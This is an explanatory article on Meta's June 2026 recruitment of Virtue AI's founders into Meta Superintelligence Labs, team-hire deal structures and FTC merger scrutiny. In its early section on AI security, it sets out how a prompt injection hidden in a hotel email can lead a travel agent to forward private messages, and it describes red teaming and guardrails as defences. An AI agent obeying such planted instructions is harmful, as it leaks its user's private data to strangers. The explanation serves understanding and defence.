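# Meta's June 2026 recruitment of the Virtue AI team into Meta Superintelligence Labs

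## Who Meta and Virtue AI were in June 2026

In June 2026 Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, recruited three of the four founders of Virtue AI, a small startup that sold software for testing and protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds Meta's AI models and products, along with other members of their team. The terms stayed private. Axios first reported the move on 25 June in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, drawing on an internal Meta post. On 2 October, 99 days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, for the news site Semafor, that Meta was letting the group go.

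### What an AI security company does

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools such as email, files or payments as well as answer questions. A chatbot asked about a trip to Lisbon suggests flights, while an agent with access to the traveller's mailbox, calendar and bank card books one, blocks out the dates and writes to the hotel. A personal agent does this kind of work for one user, through that user's own accounts. *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a long article published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone in July 2026, says that agents have shifted the worry from an AI saying something wrong to an AI doing something wrong.

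Suppose the hotel's reply contains an instruction, in white type the traveller can't see, to forward the last ten messages in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent reads it along with the rest of the email and may obey. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of whose instructions to follow. The hidden instruction could also be in a web page or a shared document. With a plain chatbot, as Leiphone points out, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer, but an agent that can read files and run commands may act on the injected instruction.

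Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find its faults before somebody else does. For the travel agent, testers might write several hundred malicious hotel replies and record which ones succeed. A guardrail is a separate check that flags or blocks unsafe inputs, outputs or actions once the system is in use. In this example, it would detect ten private messages in an outgoing email to an unknown address and stop the email. A careful company wants both, since no round of tests covers everything that strangers will eventually write.

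Many AI failures, unlike the hotel email, involve no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot, which nobody had tampered with, told a customer about a bereavement discount on terms the airline did not offer, and the airline had to honour it. AI safety means keeping a system from causing harm, whatever the cause, while AI security means protecting it from attack and misuse. The Air Canada case is a safety failure by these definitions, but Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* gives it as an example of the "preventable security breaches" that led the founders to start their company. Gold also uses both terms, calling Virtue AI an AI safety startup and, two paragraphs later, an AI security startup.

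The loose usage is somewhat excusable, because Virtue AI tested its clients' systems for hallucinations (confident false statements, which need no attacker) as well as for prompt injections. According to Leiphone, Li also holds that alignment, meaning whether a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is hard to separate from security once AI systems act. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does the same damage whether a hidden instruction or its own mistake caused the deletion. The distinction still matters for judging what Meta was hiring, because skill at stopping malicious emails does not automatically carry over to working out whether a very capable model would cause harm without any attacker.

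### Virtue AI

Four academics founded the company in 2024, according to *Virtue AI*, a short profile by one of its investors, the venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners. Li, from the University of Illinois, was chief executive, and Song, from the University of California, Berkeley, sat on the board. Koyejo was chief responsible AI officer and Carlos Guestrin was chief scientist; both came from Stanford. Guestrin is the only founder not named among Meta's hires.

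All four had research careers before they had a product. The company credited them with more than 80 combined years of work on AI safety and security, an average of more than 20 each, which is probably a generous count. Li had won a Sloan Research Fellowship and the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers, among other honours that Leiphone lists. Song co-directs a Berkeley centre on "responsible, decentralized intelligence", according to the Korean news report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026).

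In April 2025 Virtue AI announced that it had raised $30 million in a seed round and a Series A. It did not say how much it raised in each round. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst Ventures, led the investment. Prosperity7, Factory and Osage University Partners also took part, as did Lip-Bu Tan, Amarjit Gill and Chris Ré individually. Tan was also a founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst.

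Virtue AI had about 20 people at the time, and Li told Axios that it planned to reach around 50 within the year by hiring machine-learning specialists and people to find business. Neither Virtue AI nor Meta gave a headcount in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company reached that size, and the "other team members" in the Axios report could be anything from a handful of engineers to most of a company of 50.

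Two customers, Uber and Glean, gave testimonials for the April 2025 funding announcement. Uber was working with Virtue AI on content-safety guardrails for its generative AI applications. Glean, which makes AI search and assistant software for workplaces, credited the startup with helping it stay ahead of new threats. Lightspeed had also invested in Glean, so Glean's praise is a little less independent than Uber's. Testimonials in a funding announcement also show only that customers used the product, not how heavily they relied on it. Axios mentioned other clients in finance, healthcare and information technology, as well as "several frontier labs", meaning companies that train the most capable models. Gold later said Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, both direct rivals of Meta, and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency of the US Commerce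 Department.

According to Leiphone, banks and insurers were the first to treat this kind of product as a necessity, because regulators watch them closely and they hold a lot of sensitive data. A bank's head of security wanted to know whether an AI system could go live, and afterwards wanted logs to show an auditor. Leiphone also reported that Meta was a customer of Virtue AI before anyone discussed hiring the team. That is plausible and would explain how the two sides met, but the article closely follows Li's point of view and cites no contract or Meta official for the claim.

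### Meta Superintelligence Labs

MSL was barely a year old when it took on the Virtue AI group. It grew out of the lukewarm reception of Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, after which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began asking outsiders for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, cofounder of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the two men's account from a podcast, in which they spoke by phone and Wang sent a long memo two days later. Wang's first principle was that Meta did not need many people, only very good ones working close together. His second was that it should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg announced MSL in June 2025, with Wang leading it as chief AI officer.

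On 19 August 2025 Meta divided the division into four units. Urwin, in *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, describes them for the technology site Built In, and Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which drew on Wang's memo to staff, agrees on their roles:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, develops the large language models.
- FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's long-standing research lab, works on long-term science under Rob Fergus.
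- Products and Applied Research, under Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, puts models into the products that Meta's users see.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, looked after the computing infrastructure.

Fortune (2025) wrote at the time that the heads of the groups all reported to Wang. Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, was chief scientist. Friedman was probably junior to Wang. An organisation chart that The Information updated in January 2026 lists the two as co-leads of MSL, but it shows only Wang reporting to Zuckerberg, and nearly 30 of the roughly 60 senior people on it reported directly to Wang.

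By the time of the Virtue AI hires, this plan was ten months old and Meta had reorganised around it several times, but the plan still held for research and products. New Market Pitch's *What is happening inside Meta's AI unit?* (2026), last updated on 14 June, lists all four units as in place. The article would be weak evidence alone, because New Market Pitch sells market research and the article is a digest of other outlets' reporting. But eleven days later Axios described Friedman as an MSL executive and Fergus as head of FAIR, the two men the Virtue AI founders would report to.

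In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, Products and Applied Research, and MSL Infra, but none from TBD Lab. Days later it moved Vishal Shah from running its metaverse work to leading AI product under Friedman, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025). In November Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, who had helped launch FAIR, announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

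Infrastructure had changed more. In January 2026 Zuckerberg created Meta Compute to secure the data centres and electricity for future models. Fortune (2026) reported that Santosh Janardhan, a longtime Meta executive, would keep running the data centre network within it. His co-head was Daniel Gross, one of the AI recruits of summer 2025. Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* reported that both answered directly to Zuckerberg. This put a large part of the computing effort outside Wang's chain of command. According to TinyFish, Ramani then announced her departure on 14 April 2026. TinyFish is a poor source, since the same item puts Meta's 2026 capital spending at $60–65 billion, about half the company's real forecast. It also doesn't name a successor, so it is unclear who ran MSL Infra in June.

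In March 2026 Meta also set up an Applied AI Engineering organisation, alongside MSL, to produce data for model development. Despite the similar name, it was separate from Friedman's unit, and its head, Maher Saba, reported to Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. By June it had some 6,500 people, roughly 8% of Meta's workforce, and was in open revolt. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported on 18 June that Meta had drafted elite engineers into labelling data, and that even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious". The Virtue AI hires became public one week later. They were joining a different part of Meta, but at a time of considerable internal trouble over how the company staffed its AI work.

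Meta was working toward what Zuckerberg calls "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows its user deeply and helps with that user's own goals, which in practice meant personal agents. In March 2026 Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people make their own agents. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reported that they would work on agents within MSL. The same month Meta bought Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, and its two creators also joined MSL. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April. Meta put it into the Meta AI app first and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and its smart glasses.

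None of these was yet a personal agent that the public could use. Meta launched one, the Muse app, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Witman cites a market-research estimate of more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. The launch came less than eleven weeks after the Axios report, so work on the agent was probably well advanced when the Virtue AI group arrived. Consistent with this, Leiphone reports that Meta's plans for "personalized agents" made Li's team take the move seriously.

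Meta was far larger than Virtue AI. About 3.56 billion people used at least one Meta app on an average day in March 2026, and in the spring Meta expected to make $125–145 billion in capital investments over the year. At the lower end of that range, it would spend the equivalent of Virtue AI's entire $30 million about every two hours.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Li, Song, Koyejo and Guestrin found Virtue AI |
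| April 2025 | Virtue AI announces $30 million in funding; Meta's Llama 4 disappoints |
| June 2025 | Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 19 August 2025 | Meta divides MSL into four units |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in three of the four units |
| January 2026 | Zuckerberg creates Meta Compute |
| March 2026 | Meta hires the Dreamer team and sets up Applied AI Engineering |
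| April 2026 | MSL releases its first model, Muse Spark |
| 25 June 2026 | Axios reports the hiring of the Virtue AI founders and staff |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches the Muse personal agent in the United States |
| 2 October 2026 | Semafor reports that Meta is letting the Virtue AI hires go |

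## How the deal was structured

Meta hired people from Virtue AI, and no outlet has reported that it bought the company. Nearly everything known about how the hires came about is in two articles. Axios saw the internal Meta post that announced the hires, and Leiphone published its account almost three weeks later. Neither article gives a price.

### From customer to recruits

According to Leiphone, Meta was a hard client to win because it had its own model, product and security teams and little use for an outside supplier with a single tool. After using Virtue AI's products for some time, Meta became interested in the team that built them. Leiphone does not report when this happened or how long it took.

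Leiphone reported that other companies were also interested in acquiring Virtue AI, but it did not name them or say whether any made an offer. A team that has just accepted an offer also has good reason to mention that others were interested. The claim is still believable because Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Meta for researchers, had already worked with Virtue AI.

Before choosing Meta, the team discussed how much freedom it would have to do research, whether it could stay together, and what would happen to its product and existing customers. The most important question, according to Leiphone, was whether the team would influence Meta's core systems or end up at the edge of the company. The team picked Meta because Meta's product plans and security needs matched its own work, and because of the place it would have in the organisation. Leiphone published this account eleven weeks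 before Meta let the group go, so it is decent evidence of what the team expected at the time.

Meta explained the recruitment in an internal post that Axios reported on 25 June. The company said it was shipping AI products to "billions of people" and building more capable agents, so it had to keep those systems safe and reliable.

### What is not public

The terms are private, so it is unknown how many employees moved, what Meta paid them, and whether it also paid Virtue AI. Nobody has reported a licence to Virtue AI's software, a payment to the investors who had put in $30 million, or what happened to the founders' shares. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that there was no licence or payment, because private companies rarely publish such details and few reporters followed the story.

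Axios called the deal an "arrangement" in June, and Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone used the same word in October when he told Gold that the deal "didn't work out as planned". The word could mean a contract between two companies, or a set of job offers with an understanding about who would do what.

A team hire is the best description of the deal, though a licence or some other payment may have come with it. Axios described it as the latest example of "hiring a discrete team as opposed to an entire company", and Gold also wrote of employees whom Meta had hired. Leiphone's headline uses the Chinese word for an acquisition, but Leiphone also writes that in form the deal was closer to the team acquisitions common in Silicon Valley. Guestrin's absence from the list is only weak evidence of a team hire, since a founder can also decline to join the buyer after an ordinary sale.

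### How a team hire works

People in the technology industry use "acquihire" for two kinds of deal. In the older kind, a large company buys a whole startup mainly to get its engineers, which is legally an ordinary acquisition. In the newer kind, the founders and a group of employees resign and the large company hires them without buying the startup. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman 2026), a student article in the University of Chicago Law Review, calls this a "reverse acquihire" and traces its spread to a deal that Microsoft made in March 2024.

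The startup in that case was Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Investors had put in more than $1.5 billion and valued the company at over $4 billion. Its cofounder Mustafa Suleyman announced that he was moving to Microsoft to run a new AI division, and within hours it was clear that nearly all of Inflection's 70 or so employees were going too. Microsoft then paid Inflection $650 million, of which $620 million was for a licence to its technology and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the lost staff. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, appointed new leaders and turned to selling its technology to businesses.

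Money can thus reach people by two separate routes. The employees who move get salaries, bonuses and shares from their new employer. The startup gets the licence fee, if there is one, and can pass it on to its shareholders. Suppose a startup has raised $30 million and receives a fee of $30 million. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. If the startup pays out the whole fee, the investors break even, and an engineer who held ordinary shares and did not get a job offer is left with nothing. With a fee of $100 million, the same engineer might do quite well. (These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has reported a fee for Virtue AI.)

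Actual results have varied about as widely. Fridman reports that Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion from Meta's deal with that company, while Adept AI's backers got back only what they had invested when Amazon hired Adept's founders and about two-thirds of its staff. The employees left behind often lose the value of their shares, and they may also lose their managers and any clear idea of what the company is for.

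The startup normally keeps its patents, code and brand. In the deals Fridman lists, the licences were non-exclusive, so the startup could go on using its technology and license it to others. But much of an AI company's value lies in what its employees know, such as which training methods failed or which customers' systems break in odd ways, and they take that knowledge with them. Torys (2026), a Canadian law firm, calls the companies left behind "often hollowed-out". The licence is still useful to the buyer, because without it the startup might sue if its former engineers built something similar for their new employer.

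A team hire appeals to a buyer mainly because it can choose the people it wants and leave behind the products, leases and customer contracts. Google hired thirty people from the chatbot company Character AI this way in August 2024. Such hires can still be expensive. Google paid $2.7 billion, and in the same month Amazon paid $380 million when it hired the founders and about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, a robotics startup. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, also points to speed and to the absence of a merger filing when the buyer takes no shares or assets.

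Founders also have reasons to accept such deals. They can resign without a vote, whereas selling a company generally requires the consent of its board and shareholders. Angry investors may still sue, which is one reason to pay them. A large company can also offer computing power and an audience that a startup would need years to build. This seems to have mattered to the Virtue AI team, since Leiphone describes its decision as a question of whether to enter products with billions of users.

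The hiring company also takes a risk. If the team leaves, it keeps only the work they did for it and any licence, whereas a company that had bought the startup would still own it. The lack of ownership also makes a team hire relatively easy to end, as Meta found in October.

### Scale AI, Manus and Dreamer

Meta used three other structures to get AI talent in the year before the Virtue AI deal.

| Startup | Date | What Meta obtained | Reported money |
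|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | June 2025 | 49% of the shares; the chief executive and some technical staff | $14.3 billion |
| Manus | December 2025 | The whole company, with its product and staff | More than $2 billion |
| Dreamer | March 2026 | The founders and team | Undisclosed; backers to be repaid |
| Virtue AI | June 2026 | Three of four founders and some staff | Undisclosed |

The Scale AI deal was both an investment and a recruitment. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, which valued Scale at about $29 billion. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, reported that Wang joined Meta as part of the deal. Some of Scale's top technical employees moved with Wang, while Scale stayed in business. Fridman counts this as a reverse acquihire too, but it is the only one on the list without a licence to the startup's technology.

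Meta bought Manus outright, acquiring a working business as well as a team. Manus sold subscriptions to an AI agent for research, coding and other tasks, and had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months of launch. Fortune's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025) reported that Meta planned to expand the service and use its agents across Meta's own products. Manus, which was based in Singapore but had Chinese roots, would keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website.

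In April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported on 11 June that Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems since the start of the month. Meta had also told its own employees to move their Manus projects onto Meta's systems and start no new ones. Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, about half of what Meta had reportedly paid. This was two weeks before the Virtue AI news. Meta might naturally have preferred deals with less to unwind after that, but no source says it did. Meta had also hired the Dreamer team in March, before the Chinese order, which is another reason to doubt this explanation.

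Meta's deal with Dreamer is the closest match to its deal with Virtue AI, and Axios also compared the two. In both cases Meta hired the founders and other staff of a small startup into MSL, announced the move in an internal post that reporters saw, and did not disclose the terms. But Bloomberg also reported that Dreamer's backers would get their money back, so somebody must have agreed to provide money beyond the new employees' pay. Because the deals are similar, it is reasonable to guess that Virtue AI's investors received similar treatment, but there is no report of it.

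### How US merger review treats team hires

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, or HSR Act, requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a large acquisition. The companies must then wait, initially for up to 30 days, while officials decide whether the deal might harm competition. Congress passed the law because separating two companies after a merger is much harder than blocking the merger beforehand.

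The duty covers acquisitions of shares and assets above a certain value. The limits rise most years, and the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) lists those that took effect in mid-February:

- Up to $133.9 million, companies need not file. The limit was $126.4 million the year before, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.
- Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the answer depends on the size of the two sides. For a startup that manufactures nothing, the parties generally have to file if the startup has total assets of at least $26.8 million and the buyer has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million.
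- Above $535.5 million, they have to file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies.

Companies have treated team hires as not covered by merger filing rules, however much money was involved, because a job offer is not a purchase of shares or assets. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quoted FTC chair Andrew Ferguson on the companies' position: "[The parties'] view is they don't have to file with us at all."

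An exclusive licence can count as an asset, because an owner who promises not to let anybody else use a technology has come close to selling it. The FTC has an explicit rule to this effect for pharmaceutical patents, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015. National Law Review reported that the FTC, in material supporting the rule, said exclusive licences in other industries "remain potentially reportable". A non-exclusive licence usually does not count as an asset. A letter on the FTC's website quotes an old staff position that granting a non-exclusive patent or trademark licence does not involve acquiring an asset. This probably helps explain why the licences in team hires have been non-exclusive.

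In 2017 the two agencies wrote that they would apply merger analysis to a licence that is non-exclusive in name if it is exclusive in practice. Fridman suggests that Inflection's licence to Microsoft might be an example, since Inflection changed its business after its staff left and may no longer have been using what it had licensed. But Fridman doubts that a rule about licences would achieve much, because Microsoft could have paid less for the licence and more for the promise not to sue, and the same $650 million would have reached Inflection's investors.

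The FTC also has a rule against structuring a deal to avoid filing. Its best-known recent use concerned Canon's purchase of a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba sold all the voting shares to a company created for the deal for $900 and sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion, which let Canon pay before the agencies had reviewed the deal. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 to settle. According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), the FTC was starting to ask whether some unreported team hires break this rule.

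Fridman wants the agencies to go further and treat a team hire as the purchase of a startup's know-how. When the government has made merging companies sell part of their business, its orders have listed know-how among the assets for sale, and one defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if a company can sell such knowledge, another company can buy it. No court has accepted this argument for a team hire, and no order of this kind has defined employees themselves as assets. The argument also makes it hard to say where ordinary recruitment ends, since companies that compete for engineers tend to push up their pay. Fridman proposes looking at the money, the number of people who move and whether the buyer takes over the startup's former work. For Virtue AI, the first two are unknown.

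FTC officials talked about these deals throughout the first half of 2026. In January Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine them closely. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reported his view that no single rule determined when a team hire becomes an acquisition that companies must report. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reported that another commissioner, Mark Meador, said the same month that the FTC could examine talent deals even when the companies had made no filing. Meador worried that a large company might hire scarce specialists mainly to keep them from its rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". In February several senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to look into what they called "de facto mergers".

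In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification and Report Form* (2026), published on 25 March, the agencies wrote that they had seen more unreported deals that in practice remove a competitor from the market, some of which combined licences with team hires. They asked whether the existing rules "adequately capture" such deals and gave the public until 26 May to answer. On 26 March, the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

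In February, a federal court in Texas threw out the agencies' expanded notification form, and they went back to the old one while the FTC appealed. This changed how much companies had to tell the agencies about a deal, but not whether they had to report team hires.

In an MLex interview published on 18 June, one week before the Virtue AI report, FTC chair Ferguson said the agency had got better at finding team hires before they closed and was still studying whether its legal tools were sufficient. Ferguson distinguished the small deals that Silicon Valley had made since at least the 2000s, often for a handful of engineers, from recent ones worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The billion-dollar deals made the chair "a little nervous". In July, *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), an overview by another law firm, Goodwin, described talent-and-licensing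 deals as "squarely on their radar". Enforcement was much more limited. The FTC opened an investigation of the Microsoft–Inflection deal in 2024 and had announced no findings by May 2026.

No source shows that merger review shaped the Virtue AI deal or that the FTC looked into it. Virtue AI was a supplier to Meta, so the deal did not remove a direct competitor. Meador's concern about companies hiring specialists to keep them from rivals would be more relevant, because Virtue AI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody has reported that Meta had this motive.

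Virtue AI may also have been too small for the filing rules to matter. It had announced $30 million in funding by April 2025 and then had more than a year of salaries to pay. Without further investment or substantial revenue, its total assets could easily have fallen below $26.8 million by June 2026. In that case, Meta could have bought the whole company for up to $535.5 million without a filing, so it would not have needed a team hire to avoid one.

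## What happened to the company, its customers and its work for rival labs

A team hire leaves the startup in existence, so Virtue AI could have continued after June 2026 with whoever stayed, but it is unclear whether it did. No public statement from Virtue AI or Meta has surfaced about who ran the company after three founders left, whether it still sold its products, or what it told its customers.

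### What was left of Virtue AI

The company showed no outward sign of winding down that spring. In January 2026 it launched AgentSuite, a set of tools for testing and controlling AI agents. In March it added a test environment with more than 50 simulated versions of workplace software such as Gmail and Salesforce, according to TechIntelPro's *Virtue AI Launches Agent ForgingGround for Enterprise-Scale AI Red-Teaming* (2026). Axios reported the move to Meta 14 weeks later, when customers who had signed up for the new product may barely have finished setting it up.

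In September 2026 the website of Lightspeed, which had invested in Virtue AI, still gave the company's status as "Private". This proves little, because the label probably means only that a company has not listed its shares or been sold, and a startup with no staff could still be private. The page also named Li as chief executive and Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer, about three months after Meta hired them. Li might have kept the title while working at Meta, but more likely Lightspeed had not updated the page.

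No source confirms that Carlos Guestrin, the one founder not named among the hires, stayed with the company or took charge of it, although Guestrin would have been the obvious person to run what remained. There is slight evidence that Guestrin was already less involved by the start of the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the blog post that introduced AgentSuite and named its writers as Li, Song and Koyejo, the same three people Meta later hired. But this is only one post, and a chief scientist with a job at Stanford might have had no part in writing it anyway.

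The customers had more at stake than the investors' web page suggests. In January the company's press release, *Virtue AI introduces first end-to-end security platform for enterprise AI agents*, listed Uber, Zoom and the investment manager AllianceBernstein among its customers. The testimonials in the release reveal little about how much customers relied on the products. Glean and AllianceBernstein both credit "our collaboration with Virtue AI" with helping them stay ahead of emerging threats, in wording so similar that one person at Virtue AI probably drafted both.

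If Virtue AI stopped work, a customer that had paid for a round of red teaming would still have the results, but one that used its guardrails would be worse off. AgentSuite included a gateway between a company's agents and all the tools they used, so removing it meant either finding a replacement first or letting the agents run unchecked. Keeping it would also have become riskier over time, because attackers keep inventing new methods. Virtue AI's sales pitch was that its researchers quickly turned those methods into better guardrails, but some of those researchers now worked for Meta.

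The team had discussed these customers before accepting Meta's offer, but Leiphone did not report what it decided to do about them.

### Work for OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST

Virtue AI named OpenAI as a customer in the January press release, along with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. Gold also reported the connection but did not describe the work.

As a customer, OpenAI might have bought Virtue AI's software and run it on its own systems, in which case the startup's staff may have seen few of the results. Or it might have paid the staff to look for faults in its models, in which case they would know what they found. Leiphone describes joint work with leading AI labs on safety evaluations of models and agents, which suggests the second arrangement for at least some labs, but it does not name them.

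OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains how OpenAI uses outside assessors. It names METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, which all specialize in testing advanced models, but not Virtue AI. The omission is only weak evidence against a close relationship between OpenAI and Virtue AI, because the named assessors are examples and OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate activity.

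The evidence that Virtue AI worked for Anthropic is thinner. The January customer list doesn't include Anthropic, although it ends with "and more". A March TechIntelPro article called Virtue AI a trusted partner of OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, but it reads like a rewritten company announcement. Gold also named Anthropic. The only specific work on record is a set of red-teaming tests that Virtue AI ran in spring 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to AIM Research's *Virtue AI Raises 30 Million To Guard AI Safety Like A Hawk*. The tests required no partnership, because both models were already public and Virtue AI could have tested them as an ordinary paying customer.

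Gold is also the source for the claim that Virtue AI worked with NIST, the US standards agency. 전 wrote a day later that Virtue AI had carried out AI security projects with the agency, but that article mostly retells Gold's and probably isn't independent confirmation. NIST also runs an AI consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. Its member list, updated on 20 October 2026, includes Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and several testing organisations, but not Virtue AI. The startup could have worked with NIST under a separate agreement, or been a member and left before the update. The University of California, Berkeley, and a group at the University of Illinois are on the list, so Song and Li might also have dealt with NIST through their universities.

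Virtue AI probably did some kind of work for all three. How much its staff learned about unreleased models matters more to the dispute over such hires, but nobody has reported that.

### When a lab hires its rivals' tester

A tester might discover that a rival's agent will obey any instruction disguised as a calendar invitation, and then take a job at Meta. The tester could then check whether Meta's agent has the same fault, avoid a defence that the rival had tried without success, or tell Meta's marketing department about the rival's fault. Checking Meta's agent would be good for Meta's users, but it would still use information that the rival had shared for a different purpose.

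Contracts generally forbid this. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, who all sign non-disclosure agreements. Under those terms, the assessor's findings and the terms of the contract are confidential. The assessor may not use confidential information, "commercially or otherwise", except to do the work for OpenAI, and needs OpenAI's written approval to publish research based on that work.

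In one excerpt, the confidentiality duty ends two years after the information was shared, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they are trade secrets. It is not known whether Virtue AI signed anything similar. If it did, almost nothing it learned would have been free to use by June 2026, because the company only started in 2024. Changing jobs would not normally release the staff either, since employees usually sign their own confidentiality agreements and trade secret law applies wherever they work.

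These rules protect documents better than they control what people remember. An engineer who knows that a certain defence failed at OpenAI will probably not spend a month building it at Meta, and OpenAI would find it very hard to prove why. But much of a good tester's ability is general skill at inventing attacks, which the founders had developed over many years of university research and which rivals have no claim on. There is no report that OpenAI, Anthropic or anybody else accused the Virtue AI group of misusing confidential information.

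Meta's rivals also lost an outside tester, because OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason after June not to send unreleased models to people on Meta's payroll. OpenAI says it wants outside assessments partly to protect against "self-confirmation", since people who built a system tend to look for the failures they already have in mind. Meta, which had been a Virtue AI customer, lost an outside tester too, as any of the team who assessed its models would now do so as its employees.

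The Virtue AI team's independence before it joined Meta is easy to exaggerate. Sherwood News quoted Tang, of the testing startup Haize Labs, arguing that models need a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". Tang also said that OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its red teaming. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results, but a small company that hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften its criticism. An outside firm is still in a stronger position than an employee, because it can lose one client and keep the rest.

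The large labs could replace Virtue AI fairly easily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with the testing company Gray Swan on a large contest in attacking AI agents, which CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. OpenAI has said that early access to its agent product, ChatGPT Agent, helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and that CAISI red-teamed the product after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers tried several versions of the company's system for blocking misuse before Anthropic released the models concerned.

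Most of Virtue AI's other customers could not turn to these testers. A bank can't ask a government institute to check its customer-service agent every week, and METR does not sell guardrails. These customers' main alternatives are other commercial suppliers, which large AI labs can also hire or buy.

The best argument for moving testers inside a lab is that they can act earlier. According to Leiphone, inside red teams are suited to finding problems continuously during training and product development, while outside teams are useful for catching blind spots at important releases. OpenAI, for example, had outside red teamers attack a near-final version of its o1 model, then made only small improvements, such as better formatting, and left the underlying model unchanged. A tester who finds a deep fault that late can ask for a delay or an extra guardrail, but an employee might have found it months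 earlier, when changing the training was easier.

Some tests also need resources that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the experiment, which required infrastructure and skills that are rare outside major labs. OpenAI changed its final procedure after hearing from them.

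Hiring testers does not help if the employer ignores their findings or they do not stay long enough to change anything. Meta let the Virtue AI group go after about three months. By then its rivals had lost a supplier, whether or not Meta gained much from the hires.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI had made a similar move on 9 March 2026, when it announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo was founded in 2024, like Virtue AI, and had 23 employees. It started as free open-source software and later added a paid version for businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it by the time of the sale. OpenAI planned to build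 the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

Promptfoo's users faced much the same problem as Virtue AI's. A company that used the software to test a model from Anthropic or Google would soon depend on a supplier owned by OpenAI. But on the day of the announcement, OpenAI told users it would keep developing the open-source software. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that OpenAI also promised on X to keep the existing licence and continue supporting current customers.

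Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep working with "a diverse range of providers and models", but OpenAI's own announcement does not repeat that promise. OpenAI would have more commercial reason to break it than any of the others. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* called OpenAI's public commitments limited but important for current users. OpenAI gave no end date for those commitments and stated no penalty for breaking them.

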